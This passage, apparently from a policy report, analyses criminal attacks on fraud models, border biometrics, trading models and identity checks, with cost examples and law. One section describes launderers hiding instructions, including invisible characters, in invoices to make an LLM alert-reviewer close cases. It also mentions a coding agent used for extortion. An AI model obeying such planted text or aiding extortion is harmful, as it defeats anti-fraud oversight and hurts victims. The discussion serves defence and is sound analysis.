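*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated a thief evading fraud-detection models, using data from an Italian bank. The thief began with modest payments from 30 victims' accounts, waited for the bank to retrain its model, then raised the amounts and repeated the process for up to two months. With little or no knowledge of the bank's model, he stole between €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the model and his strategy. The bank detected fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent large losses.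 The thief screened payments with his own approximation of the bank's model, which rejected about nine in ten and so slowed the attack.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from retraining. The planted payments were about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions, which seems too few to change what a model learns about customers in general. The victims' own profiles may have mattered more. After one successful theft, the recipient is no longer new, and each further theft raises the average that the bank compares the next one against. That could happen even if the bank never retrained its model. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made no substantial difference to the attack.

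The simulation also assumes that a victim stays unprotected until the model flags a payment. But many victims would notice the missing money within two months and complain, and the bank could then correct the labels. A mule has no reason to complain, so poisoning may be a greater danger to laundering models than to fraud models.

As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered genuine payments to resemble hidden frauds and trained models to recognise the altered payments. Against a thief with limited knowledge, this typically cut losses by 32% to 96% and sometimes stopped the attack entirely, though one of the six models benefited much less. It also increased the number of false alarms by 13% to 83%.

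### Hired accounts and divided banks

Criminals mostly use simpler methods. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most card fraudsters do not consider the cardholder's habits before first using a stolen card. There seems to be no confirmed case of an organised group training a surrogate of a bank's model. This fits the argument that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. To move money, they often pay somebody for the use of an account.

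A hired account holder gives the bank's software little to detect. The identity is real, the phone is the customer's own, and the account may have a history of years of ordinary wages and purchases. This may be why the second Hong Kong group seems to have moved most of its money through hired accounts, despite its success with altered identity cards.

Mules also add expense and risk, because they want payment and may steal the money or talk to the police. If a bank typically freezes a mule account after €5,000 has passed through it, a group needs 200 accounts to move €1 million. If better monitoring cuts that to €2,500, the group needs 400. Better monitoring can therefore make laundering more expensive without catching every mule, but it may also lead recruiters to approach twice as many young people.

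Heijmans and colleagues list three documented ways of hiding transfers: splitting them into smaller ones, sending them through intermediaries and timing them to stay below reporting thresholds. None requires knowledge of machine learning, and some reporting thresholds are public because the law sets them.

Using several banks makes all three more effective. Suppose a group sends €90,000 from one account to nine mules, who pass it on to a single recipient. A bank that held all 11 accounts could see the money spread out and come together again. If each mule uses a different bank, each of those banks sees only one customer receive €10,000 and send it on. That may look odd, but the customer could also be making an ordinary large purchase, such as a car.

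### Language models that review alerts

Language models could do some of the reading that takes up much of investigators' time. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses retrieved documents to assess money-laundering alerts and explains its reasoning. The paper warns that such systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model will read.

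*AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or a web page. A launderer would need indirect injection because he doesn't use the bank's reviewing model himself, though he writes much of what it may read, including payment references, invoices and explanations of where his money came from. The instructions can be invisible to an employee who opens the same file. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists invisible characters and look-alike letters among the ways to get instructions past a filter.

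The evidence that prompt injection would work on a model reviewing alerts is still indirect. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested a simulated banking agent and found that injected messages could make it reveal personal data. That agent carried out tasks for a customer rather than judging whether the customer was a criminal. There seem to be no public experiments, even from 2026, that measure how often injected text makes a model close a money-laundering alert, and no confirmed crimes of this kind.

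The risk deserves attention anyway, because a bank might use one model for all its files. A launderer who bribes an investigator can influence only the cases that person handles, but wording that misleads the model might work on every case, and criminals could share it. The attempt is risky for them, though, because an honest customer has no reason to hide instructions in an invoice. A bank that finds hidden instructions has strong grounds to investigate the account.

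*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* recommends cleaning the input, retrieving policy documents only from approved sources and filtering the model's output. A more basic precaution is to let the model summarise a file but not close it, and to calculate the risk score separately, using numbers that the text cannot affect. This saves less labour, and it works only if employees read the files themselves instead of approving hundreds of summaries a day.

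### What the defences cost honest customers

Sharing data between institutions is the most direct answer to criminals who split their activity across them. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) tested a method on a dataset with 49 million accounts. Of 100 groups sampled from those it detected, 59 were laundering groups, in which more than half the accounts were known to be illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two were not involved in laundering. The sample does not show how many groups the method missed. Some members of the 39 mixed groups may have dealt with a criminal only by chance. If banks share suspicions as well as data, a mistake at one bank could leave an innocent person without an account anywhere.

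Delaying payments gives customers and staff time to notice a fraud. A bank could hold every payment to a new recipient for a day, because thieves find it hard to avoid using new recipients. Suppose 50,000 of the million payments in the earlier example go to new recipients, and all 1,000 frauds are among them. The delay would then apply to the 100 frauds that the model missed, but also to 49,000 honest payments, some of them urgent. It would do little for victims who still believe the fraudster's story the next day.

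Keeping the rules secret costs less, but results from Carminati and colleagues suggest that hiding only the list of features achieves little. Limiting what criminals learn from refusals is probably more useful. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* advises restricting access to counterfactual explanations, which describe the changes that would have led to a different decision, because they could help people evade the system. However, an honest customer whose payment the bank has blocked wants the same information and may be unable to fix the problem without it.

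Human review can correct many of the model's mistakes. If each of the 10,000 alerts in the example took ten minutes to review, the bank would need about 1,670 hours of work, costing roughly €67,000 at €40 an hour. That would stop 900 frauds worth €1.8 million, so the review easily pays for itself. The bank has less commercial reason to pay for careful investigations of money laundering, because it does not usually lose the money that passes through.

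Random checks, which work well against smugglers who send many containers, are of little use here. After the model has flagged 10,000 payments, 100 frauds remain among the other 990,000. An employee who checked 1,000 of those payments at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any fraud.

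## How a failed check can disrupt payments, travel and markets

A theft becomes a disruption when people the criminals did not target lose a service they depend on. Most of the crimes described so far caused losses to only one bank or customer at a time. The Hong Kong groups opened 49 accounts with altered identity cards, and fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, but in both cases other people could still pay their bills.

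No confirmed criminal attack on an AI model has disrupted payments, travel or markets across an economy. The best evidence on how this might happen comes from related events, including a border system that could not handle holiday crowds and a ransomware attack on ordinary airport software.

How much a wave of fraud affects honest customers depends partly on how many extra alerts staff can review. A bank might handle a million payments a day and flag 10,000, the most its staff can review. If fraud doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 payments a day, the bank might lower the score that triggers an alert and flag 20,000. The backlog would then grow by 10,000 payments a day and reach 70,000 after a week. At least nine in ten of those would be honest, and some would be wages or payments to suppliers. The bank could release them without review, which would let through any fraudulent payments among them,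 or hold them and delay honest customers.

Another response to a failed check is to withdraw the service. Police in Haryana recommended this on a small scale when they advised people who seldom used India's fingerprint payment system to switch off their own access. This protects them from cloned fingerprints, but they may have to travel to a distant branch for cash.

### The border check that authorities kept switching off

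The Entry/Exit System (EES) is an EU database that records when short-stay visitors from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area, where European countries have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. According to The Connexion's *French border checks*, officials normally store a visitor's passport details, facial image and right-hand fingerprints at the first crossing, then check either the face or the fingerprints at later crossings. The system began operating in stages from 12 October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026. Its problems in 2026 came from congestion and faulty equipment rather than crime, but they show what authorities do when a biometric check becomes too slow to use.

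The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) allowed authorities to suspend the system at a crossing point during the first 180 days if it broke down or queues became excessive. For the next 90 days, they could stop taking biometrics for up to six hours when queues were too long. The regulation extended this period by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files created in the first phase contained biometric data. The extension took effect, so more than a fifth of those files must have lacked biometric data.

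Each suspension was limited to six hours, but the European Commission told The Connexion that nothing in the rules stopped a new six-hour period from starting when the last one ended. French authorities used the suspensions heavily, partly because the equipment meant to speed up registration did not work properly.

In late December 2025, Portugal's government suspended the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) at Lisbon airport for three months and brought in soldiers to help at the border, according to heise online's *Smart Borders under pressure*. Passengers there had faced seven-hour delays, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April*. Portugal Resident's *Airport agony* reports that in April, Portuguese authorities switched the checks off when queues grew and back on when they shrank. On 23 May, French border police paused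 the extra data collection at the English port of Dover, which had bookings for about 8,000 cars that day, according to AltexSoft's *Europe Eases EES Checks as Dover Queues Warn of Summer Trouble*.

Even a small shortage of capacity can make a queue keep growing. Suppose a border hall can process 1,000 travellers an hour and 950 arrive. If a new check makes each traveller take 10% longer, the hall can process only 909, and the queue grows by 41 people every hour. Larger shortages produce long queues quickly. In one of the worst cases, 3,000 passengers arrived within an hour at a small airport with four biometric booths, according to Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties*. If everyone had needed to register and each registration had taken a minute, the booths would have taken twelve and a half hours to process them all.

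Airlines wanted the option to suspend Entry/Exit System checks throughout July and August, according to Euronews' *Entry-Exit System could be a nightmare for Europe's summer travellers* (2026). The European Commission refused, saying that only about 20 of some 1,500 crossing points were having difficulties and that a suspension could disrupt the calculation of how long visitors had stayed (EMN Belgium, *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*). Business Travel News Europe's *Travel groups urge EU to extend flexible EES rules until 2027* reports that a Commission spokesperson later said the system had "broadly worked well" over the summer.

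Twenty crossing points can still matter a lot if they include major airports. Euro Prospects' *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One* cites July data showing that the average wait at Frankfurt rose from 60 to 120 minutes in a year, and reports that Brussels and Milan-Malpensa airports had switched the system off. In April, a flight from Milan to Manchester left without more than 100 passengers who were stuck in the queue, according to Which?'s consumer guide *Entry/Exit System update*.

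The permission to suspend biometric checks expired on 6 September 2026. About a week later, Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported that Brussels had informally let countries delay full enforcement indefinitely, after insisting there would be no extension. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit*, named the countries as France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece, Malta, Portugal and Switzerland. The Commission has not said publicly which countries the arrangement covers.

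### What a suspension offers a criminal

During a partial suspension, officers were still supposed to record passport details and carry out the ordinary border checks, but they lost the biometric link between a traveller and the name on the passport. Someone refused entry by one country can come back with a passport in another name, and fingerprints are among the few things likely to connect the two identities. Fingerprints can also expose someone travelling on a passport with a morphed photograph.

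By 9 April 2026 the Entry/Exit System had recorded 45 million crossings and identified 600 people as threats to EU security, according to Agence Europe's *Entry/Exit System becomes fully operational in Schengen area*. That is one for every 75,000 crossings, so a short suspension that affected 10,000 randomly chosen travellers would involve about 0.13 such people on average. The real number could be well above that, because people who expect their fingerprints to give them away have a reason to cross when nobody is taking fingerprints. The Commission's figures do not show how many of the 600 were identified through biometrics.

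Authorities could reduce that advantage by continuing to take fingerprints from a random sample of travellers. If officers sampled one traveller in 20, a smuggler moving ten people would face about a 40% chance that at least one would be fingerprinted (1 − 0.95^10), while 19 in 20 travellers would keep moving. The sample has to be random because officers who choose whom to stop may pick the people who look easiest to process.

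A failed check can also leave gaps in the records that last longer than the queues. If one crossing records a visitor's entry and another fails to record the exit, the visitor can look like somebody who overstayed. Under the European Union regulation, authorities therefore had to ignore the automatic list of overstayers during the first 180 days. The regulation also barred the EU's border agency, Frontex, from using data from that period for risk analysis, because incomplete records could mislead it. Problems with one check can also delay the introduction of another. The EU has postponed its planned online travel permit, and according to Biometric Update, a source told the Financial Times that officials wanted to sort out the EES first.

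Each false alarm from a stricter threshold or an extra liveness check takes up an officer's time. A defence that looks good in a laboratory may make a border less secure if it makes the queue so long that someone switches the whole check off.

### One supplier behind many counters

The American company Collins Aerospace supplies software that lets several airlines share the same check-in desks and boarding gates. On the night of 19 September 2025, a cyberattack on that software disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports, among others. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that the attack used ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. Staff checked in passengers by hand, but Brussels Airport could not keep up and asked airlines to cancel about half of its departures for the following Monday. British police arrested a man a few days later and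 released him on bail.

The criminals reached three airports through one shared supplier, without having to break into each one. As far as is publicly known, they did not deceive an AI model. But many banks that buy the same face matcher, or many airports that use the same scanner software, also depend on a shared supplier, and a flaw in the model could affect all of them, just as the infection affected the three airports.

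To see the effect of sharing a supplier, suppose 20 banks each have a 2% chance in a given year that criminals find a serious flaw in their identity check. In one case the flaws are independent, and in the other all 20 banks use the same product.

| | Separate products | One shared product |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks affected in a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one bank is affected | 33% | 2% |
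| Chance that five or more are affected | About 1 in 26,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 are affected | Practically zero | 2% |

The average is the same in both columns. When banks share a product, trouble comes less often but affects every bank at once. At those times, customers cannot simply move to another bank and investigators are short of time.

Real banks fall somewhere between these cases, because two products may have been trained on similar photographs and share some weaknesses. If n banks each have a probability p of failure, and ρ is the correlation between any two failures, the variance of the number that fail is:

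n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 20 banks and a correlation of only 0.3 between their failures, the variance in the number of failures is 6.7 times what it would be if they were independent. So if different companies build on the same underlying model, buying from them helps less than a bank might expect.

Sharing a large supplier also has advantages. It can afford better security staff than a small bank, can fix a flaw for every customer with one update, and may notice the same false face at several banks. Using many separate products would also give criminals more chances to find a weak one. The danger comes more from having no backup when a supplier fails than from the supplier's popularity.

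### Identity images in a supplier's hands

Suppliers can also expose the data used in a check. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers and increasingly compares their faces with their identity documents. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a company that supplies the checkpoint equipment could extract images of passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge.

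A contractor had access to the images during repairs and could copy them, according to *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. TSA promptly deleted routine passenger photographs but could not confirm that anyone had erased the contractor's copies. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) quotes the inspector general's public summary, which refers to a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy. The detailed findings are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many images were at risk.

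In an earlier case, US Customs and Border Protection failed to protect 184,000 facial images of travellers. A subcontractor copied them to its own network, where hackers found them in a 2019 breach, and at least 19 of the images appeared on the dark web, according to The Star's *Privacy of biometric data in US govt agency’s hands in doubt* (2020).

Criminal groups can use stolen images of identity documents to open accounts in other people's names, and one breach could give them thousands of names. Because banks can't stop accepting passports after a breach, they might have to require every customer to have their passport's chip read or visit a branch, including customers whose data never leaked.

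### False news and false orders

Financial markets are quicker to disrupt because automated trading programs react to one another within fractions of a second. The programs use prices, orders and sometimes news to predict where a price will go, then buy or sell without a person approving each trade. A criminal who can alter this data may be able to influence the trades they make.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Observers blamed trading programs that scan headlines, but people were selling too, and nobody knows exactly how much of the selling came from each. A hacking group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, so the aim was probably political. A criminal with the same access could have bet on falling prices beforehand,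 though investigators would look for unusually well-timed bets.

False orders work on the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. Many models use its imbalance as a clue. If B is the number of shares that buyers want near the current price, and A is the number that sellers offer, the imbalance is:

(B − A) ÷ (B + A)

If there are orders to buy 1,000 shares and orders to sell 1,000, the imbalance is 0. If a manipulator adds orders to buy 3,000 more, it rises to (4,000 − 1,000) ÷ 5,000, or 0.6. A model that has learned to associate such an imbalance with rising prices may start to buy. The manipulator sells to it and cancels his buy orders. This is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States and the EU. It is also risky, because another trader may fill the false orders before he can cancel them, leaving him with 3,000 shares he did not want.

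Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied spoofing as a kind of adversarial example. An attacker can put almost any pattern on a face, but each change to market data has to be an order a trader could really place, and larger orders tie up more money. They therefore limited the size of the orders and looked for cheap ones that would make a model predict the wrong price movement. They found that small, well-chosen orders could mislead the models. They used recorded market data, so no other trader could react to the false orders, fill them or report them.

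Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, assumed a more powerful attacker, who alters market data on its way to the victim's program. Because a live market leaves little time for calculation, they prepared one small pattern of changes in advance and added it to the data as it arrived. The pattern misled three trading algorithms on later, unseen data, including when the attacker did not know the model. The attack does not change the real market price, and only the victim sees the false figures. An attacker who can tamper with a firm's data feed has already broken into an important system and may have simpler ways to steal from the firm.

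Both experiments measured wrong predictions by individual models, so they don't show that one misled trader would set off a general fall in prices. Other traders who saw the correct data would profit by taking the opposite position, which would tend to push the price back unless many traders used similar models and made the same mistake.

The nearest criminal case predates most of today's machine-learning trading programs. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9% at its lowest point and regained much of the loss the same afternoon. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in the United States to spoofing, and the authorities said that his orders had contributed to the crash. The official inquiry in 2010 had instead emphasised a very large automated sale by an investment fund. Sarao may have helped to cause the crash, but it is unclear how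 much, and the programs that reacted to his orders were not necessarily AI models.

American exchanges now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. The halt gives people time to discover that a report was false, but it also stops honest investors from trading. This is another case of protecting a system by temporarily shutting it down.

### What regulators fear from common models

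The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, examined AI in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*. It warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that trading models might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It also discussed firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers and how AI could help cyberattackers.

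In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities, raised a similar concern about heavy reliance on a few suppliers where alternatives are scarce. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the problem and lacked good data.

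These warnings are about what could happen, mostly by accident. They also apply to crime because an attacker can deliberately exploit a shared weakness when it will do the most damage. Unlike accidents, though, attacks require criminals to find the flaw, keep it secret and earn more from it than they could elsewhere. The lack of data is also a problem, because a regulator that doesn't know which banks share an identity-checking model can't tell whether fraud at five of them is a coincidence.

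### Breaking in without fooling the model

An attacker who gets into a bank's or airport's network can bypass the model. They might change a threshold, replace a stored photograph, delete an alert, or lock the system and demand money. Some important networks seem poorly protected against this. Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, reports that another audit of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found weaknesses that could let an attacker compromise its networks.

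AI agents that write and run code could make such break-ins much cheaper to attempt. Researchers can test these agents on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

Success on a cyber range does not guarantee success against a real target, especially if nobody is defending the simulated network. A real company may notice an intruder and cut off their access. A criminal would also have to get around the safeguards that developers build into their models, or find a comparable model without them.

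If attempts are cheap, attacks could be profitable even with a low success rate. For example, if each attempt costs $200 and 1% succeed, a criminal would spend an average of $20,000 per successful break-in, which is little compared with many ransom demands. This figure excludes the cost of negotiating, laundering the ransom and avoiding arrest, which an AI agent does not remove. Repeated attempts would also give defenders more chances to recognise the method.

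In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent for extortion, stealing data from at least 17 organisations and threatening to publish it. A person directed the agent, and Anthropic did not describe any harm beyond the organisations attacked and the people whose data they held.

AI intrusion may therefore threaten these checks more immediately than adversarial examples do. The skills it uses work against almost any organisation, while a pattern that deceives one watchlist camera is useful against only a few targets. AI intrusion could also lower the cost of something criminals already know how to profit from, which fits the argument that attackers choose the cheapest method that works.

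### Who profits from a stoppage

Extortionists profit from disruption because a victim that is losing money every hour has a stronger reason to pay. An airport's check-in software is a good target for them because a failure immediately causes queues that everyone can see. Launderers and smugglers mostly want to avoid disruption, since they need banks to make transfers and ports to release containers, and a crisis brings police, new rules and frozen accounts.

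For most flaws in identity checks, criminals would probably earn more by exploiting the flaw quietly than by revealing it to demand a ransom. Suppose a group earns €20,000 a day by getting past a bank's identity check, and the bank would take 100 days to notice. The flaw is then worth €2 million. If the group reveals it on day 10 to demand a ransom, it gives up the remaining €1.8 million. If the bank has a one in four chance of paying, the group would need to demand more than €7.2 million to earn more on average than by staying quiet.

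That changes when a flaw is about to be fixed. If the group expects the bank to fix it next week, revealing it now gives up only €140,000, which is less than the €150,000 expected value of a one in four chance of a €600,000 ransom. The group could also sell what it knows to extortionists. Thieves can use stolen identity images for both fraud and extortion, first opening accounts with them and later threatening to publish them.

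Smugglers also have a limited interest in disruption. A port closed for a week is useless to them, but a busy afternoon when officers stop taking fingerprints or open fewer containers could help. A partial suspension provides roughly what they would want, a weaker check while traffic keeps flowing. There is no public evidence that criminals caused any of the EES suspensions or timed journeys to take advantage of them.

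Criminal groups can also cause a disruption that none of them wants. If ten groups find the same flaw in a bank's checks, each does best by exploiting it as fast as it can, before the others expose it. The bank then faces ten times the fraud and may have to stop letting anyone open accounts remotely, including the launderers.

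## Who must test the checks and who answers when they fail

A bank can count the customers its identity check turns away, but not the impostors it lets in. The bank therefore relies on a laboratory's report before buying an identity check, and the vendor has usually commissioned and paid for that report.

### What a certificate proves

For presentation attacks, these reports normally cite the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines two error rates, APCER and BPCER, and describes how to measure them, but it leaves laboratories and certification schemes to choose the pass mark and the attacks to test. A vendor's claim of compliance may mean only that a laboratory followed the standard's method, so a buyer has to ask for the error rates.

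The American laboratory iBeta, which tests many commercial products, has typically made 150 attempts with each of about half a dozen kinds of attack. If all 150 attempts with one kind of mask fail, that kind could still work about 2% of the time, because an attack with that success rate has roughly a 5% chance of failing 150 times in a row (0.98^150). Reusing a few masks and volunteers further weakens the evidence. The result also applies only to the product version and phones tested.

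Injection attacks need a separate test. The European standards body CEN has published a technical specification for this test, CEN/TS 18099. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification defines injection methods and instruments (roughly, the way into the system and the false data sent through it). Laboratories must also check that the product accepts genuine users. The British edition, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, so a bank needs a report on each type of attack. Neither report covers forged identity cards, which the Hong Kong groups used.

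Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* calls the European document the only formal specification for injection now in use. Members of the European Association for Biometrics are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would try. Without an agreed list, two laboratories might try different methods and both pass the same product. The international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year.

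The people who write these standards often also sell the tests. In his conference slides, *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), Kévin Carta introduces himself as editor of the two injection documents and director of a laboratory that evaluates biometric products. His expertise is useful, but his laboratory gains if regulators require more testing.

A passing test result can quickly become outdated because criminals adapt to vendors' defences. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Carta explained that the best liveness checks easily detect a fake shown on a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera. As systems get better at passing one test, criminals can therefore shift to attacks it does not measure.

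Published surveys of criminal tools go out of date just as fast. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools collected between July 2024 and April 2025. It relied on the makers' documentation rather than its own tests, and found only five tools that could work in real time, three of which could also feed a virtual camera. By December 2026, even the newest information in that sample was 19 months old.

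### Rules for proving identity online

Two other documents cover the whole process of establishing who someone is. ETSI TS 119 461, from the European telecommunications standards body, applies to companies that issue electronic signatures and certificates, like those the man in Spain tried to obtain. Its current version sets two assurance levels, Baseline and Extended, and requires independent testing of injection detection under CEN/TS 18099, according to Rantahalvari and colleagues.

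The American counterpart is NIST SP 800-63-4, the federal identity guidelines revised in 2025. For one-to-one face checks, they set a maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a maximum false non-match rate of 1 in 100. They also call for presentation attack detection, measures against injected media and periodic independent testing, including whether the system works equally well for different groups of people. The guidelines apply to federal agencies' online services. A private bank can adopt them voluntarily or buy a product that already meets them because its vendor sells to the government.

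Both documents are more useful to a buyer than a liveness certificate alone, because a fraudster needs only one weak step. But auditors examine a service only at intervals, and a vendor may update its face-matching model several times between audits.

### The AI Act's robustness duty

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. The article does not set an error rate or name a test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had largely neglected.

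The duty does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as remote face recognition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

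A system already on the market in December 2027 will fall under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Vendors of face recognition often retrain their models, so whether their older systems stay exempt will largely depend on whether regulators treat a retrained model as a significant change.

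Many of the checks that criminals attack are not on the high-risk list at all. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give these examples:

| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport chip | Not high-risk |
| Same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | High-risk |
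| Surveillance cameras that search a crowd for listed people | High-risk, and in some police uses prohibited |
| Liveness check used in identifying people at a border | May be high-risk |
| Software that looks for morphs in travel documents | Not high-risk |
| Software that detects forged documents in loan applications | Not high-risk |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Not high-risk, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |

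The guidelines are not binding. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The European Commission explains that one-to-one verification probably has little effect on fundamental rights compared with cameras that scan large numbers of people without their active involvement. This is a reasonable way to rank threats to privacy, and treating every phone that unlocks with a face as high-risk would create a lot of paperwork. But the classification is based on the danger of a system working as intended. It hardly accounts for the serious harm to someone who discovers a loan in their name because a face check accepted an impostor.

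### Would the AI Act have stopped the known frauds?

Julia Jakimenko, founder of Cyberette, is blunt about the AI Act in Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face*. The article's summary refers to the ABN AMRO case and five ways to beat a face check, and says the Act stops none of them.

The dates and locations of the known account-opening frauds are enough to rule out the EU's high-risk duties. Those duties did not yet apply when the man in Amsterdam opened his accounts or when police in Spain made their arrest, and the Hong Kong and Indonesian cases took place outside the EU.

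Even if the duties had applied everywhere, the high-risk list would not have covered the selfie comparisons or software that looks for forged documents. It probably would not have covered a search of each new selfie against earlier applicants either, because the draft guidelines do not treat identification as "remote" when people knowingly present themselves to the camera.

If the law had also covered verification, Article 15 might have led a vendor to test its product against doctored selfies, which might have stopped some of the Amsterdam applications. It would have done less against the altered cards in Hong Kong, because requiring a vendor to make its product robust does not give a bank access to the immigration authorities' photographs.

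Another part of the Act deals with fakes directly by requiring companies that provide image, video and voice generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The European Parliament and Council's amendment gave providers of generators already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. A bank could check every selfie it receives for the mark. Criminals can avoid the mark by using software whose makers ignore the rule, or may be able to remove it, but some fraudsters are as careless as the man in Amsterdam and might do neither. So the claim is right about the known cases but perhaps slightly too strong about future ones.

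### What banking law requires

Money-laundering law affects account opening more than the AI Act does. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied in the EU since October 2023, a bank should assess a system before adopting it, keep monitoring it, and include a liveness check when no employee takes part. A new EU regulation will replace most of the differing national rules on 10 July 2027. It will let banks verify customers with an identity document or with an electronic identity that meets one of the EU's two higher assurance levels. A bank may pay a vendor to run the check but remains responsible for the result.

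American rules require a bank to have procedures that give it a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. British regulations accept an electronic identity check if it is secure against fraud and misuse and gives enough assurance that customers are who they claim to be. Neither country's rules specify a biometric test or a maximum error rate for banks. A bank can therefore respond to a new attack without waiting for lawmakers, but it may not learn whether its check was good enough until a supervisor investigates.

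Supervisors often concentrate on what happens after an account opens. According to the compliance company Zyphe, the Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for inadequate checks on some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. The fine was unrelated to the deepfake accounts, but it was about 650 times the roughly €13,000 that the court awarded the bank in that case, which suggests that supervisors' fines may be a bigger risk to banks than this kind of fraud.

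The European Central Bank (ECB) has begun to look at AI more directly. In 2025 it held workshops with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection, and about half had created special policies or committees to oversee AI, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. In July 2026 the ECB told euro-area banks to have a plan by 31 October for AI-enabled cyber threats that could disrupt financial services, according to Yubico's *What the European Central Bank’s October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*. Yubico sells login security, so it has a commercial interest in reading the instruction as a reason to strengthen login security.

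### Who pays when an impostor gets through

If a fraudster takes out a loan in someone else's name, the lender generally bears the loss, because the person named never agreed to the contract. That person may still have to prove this, repair a credit record and deal with debt collectors, usually without compensation for the time it takes.

Vendors often pay little when a check fails, because contracts for business software commonly limit compensation to a sum related to the fees. A vendor that charges €1 a check may owe far less than the bank lost. New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extend to software. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial losses, so they would not help someone who lost only money through a fraudulent loan.

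If criminals use a falsely opened account as a mule account, to receive money from scam victims, the bank that opened it may lose nothing. Since October 2024, when a customer in the United Kingdom is tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, the sending and receiving firms must normally refund up to £85,000 and split the cost equally. In the United States, federal law limits consumers' losses from electronic transfers they did not authorise (to $50 if they report the problem quickly), but it generally gives less protection to people who were tricked into making the payment themselves.

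An invented example shows how these rules affect spending. A British bank unknowingly opens 100 false accounts a year, and each receives £10,000 from scam victims. A better identity check would stop 60 of them and prevent £600,000 in losses. It would cost £200,000 a year and turn away 1,000 more honest applicants, each worth £150 to the bank, bringing the total cost to £350,000.

If the victims bear the losses, the bank has no financial reason to buy the check. If the bank has to refund half the losses, the check saves it £300,000, which is still £50,000 less than the check costs. Buying it makes financial sense for the bank only if the bank has to refund more than about 58% of the losses, even though the check would prevent far more harm than it costs. But making banks refund all losses would give them a stronger reason to reject anyone who looked slightly unusual.

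### Counting attacks and testing independently

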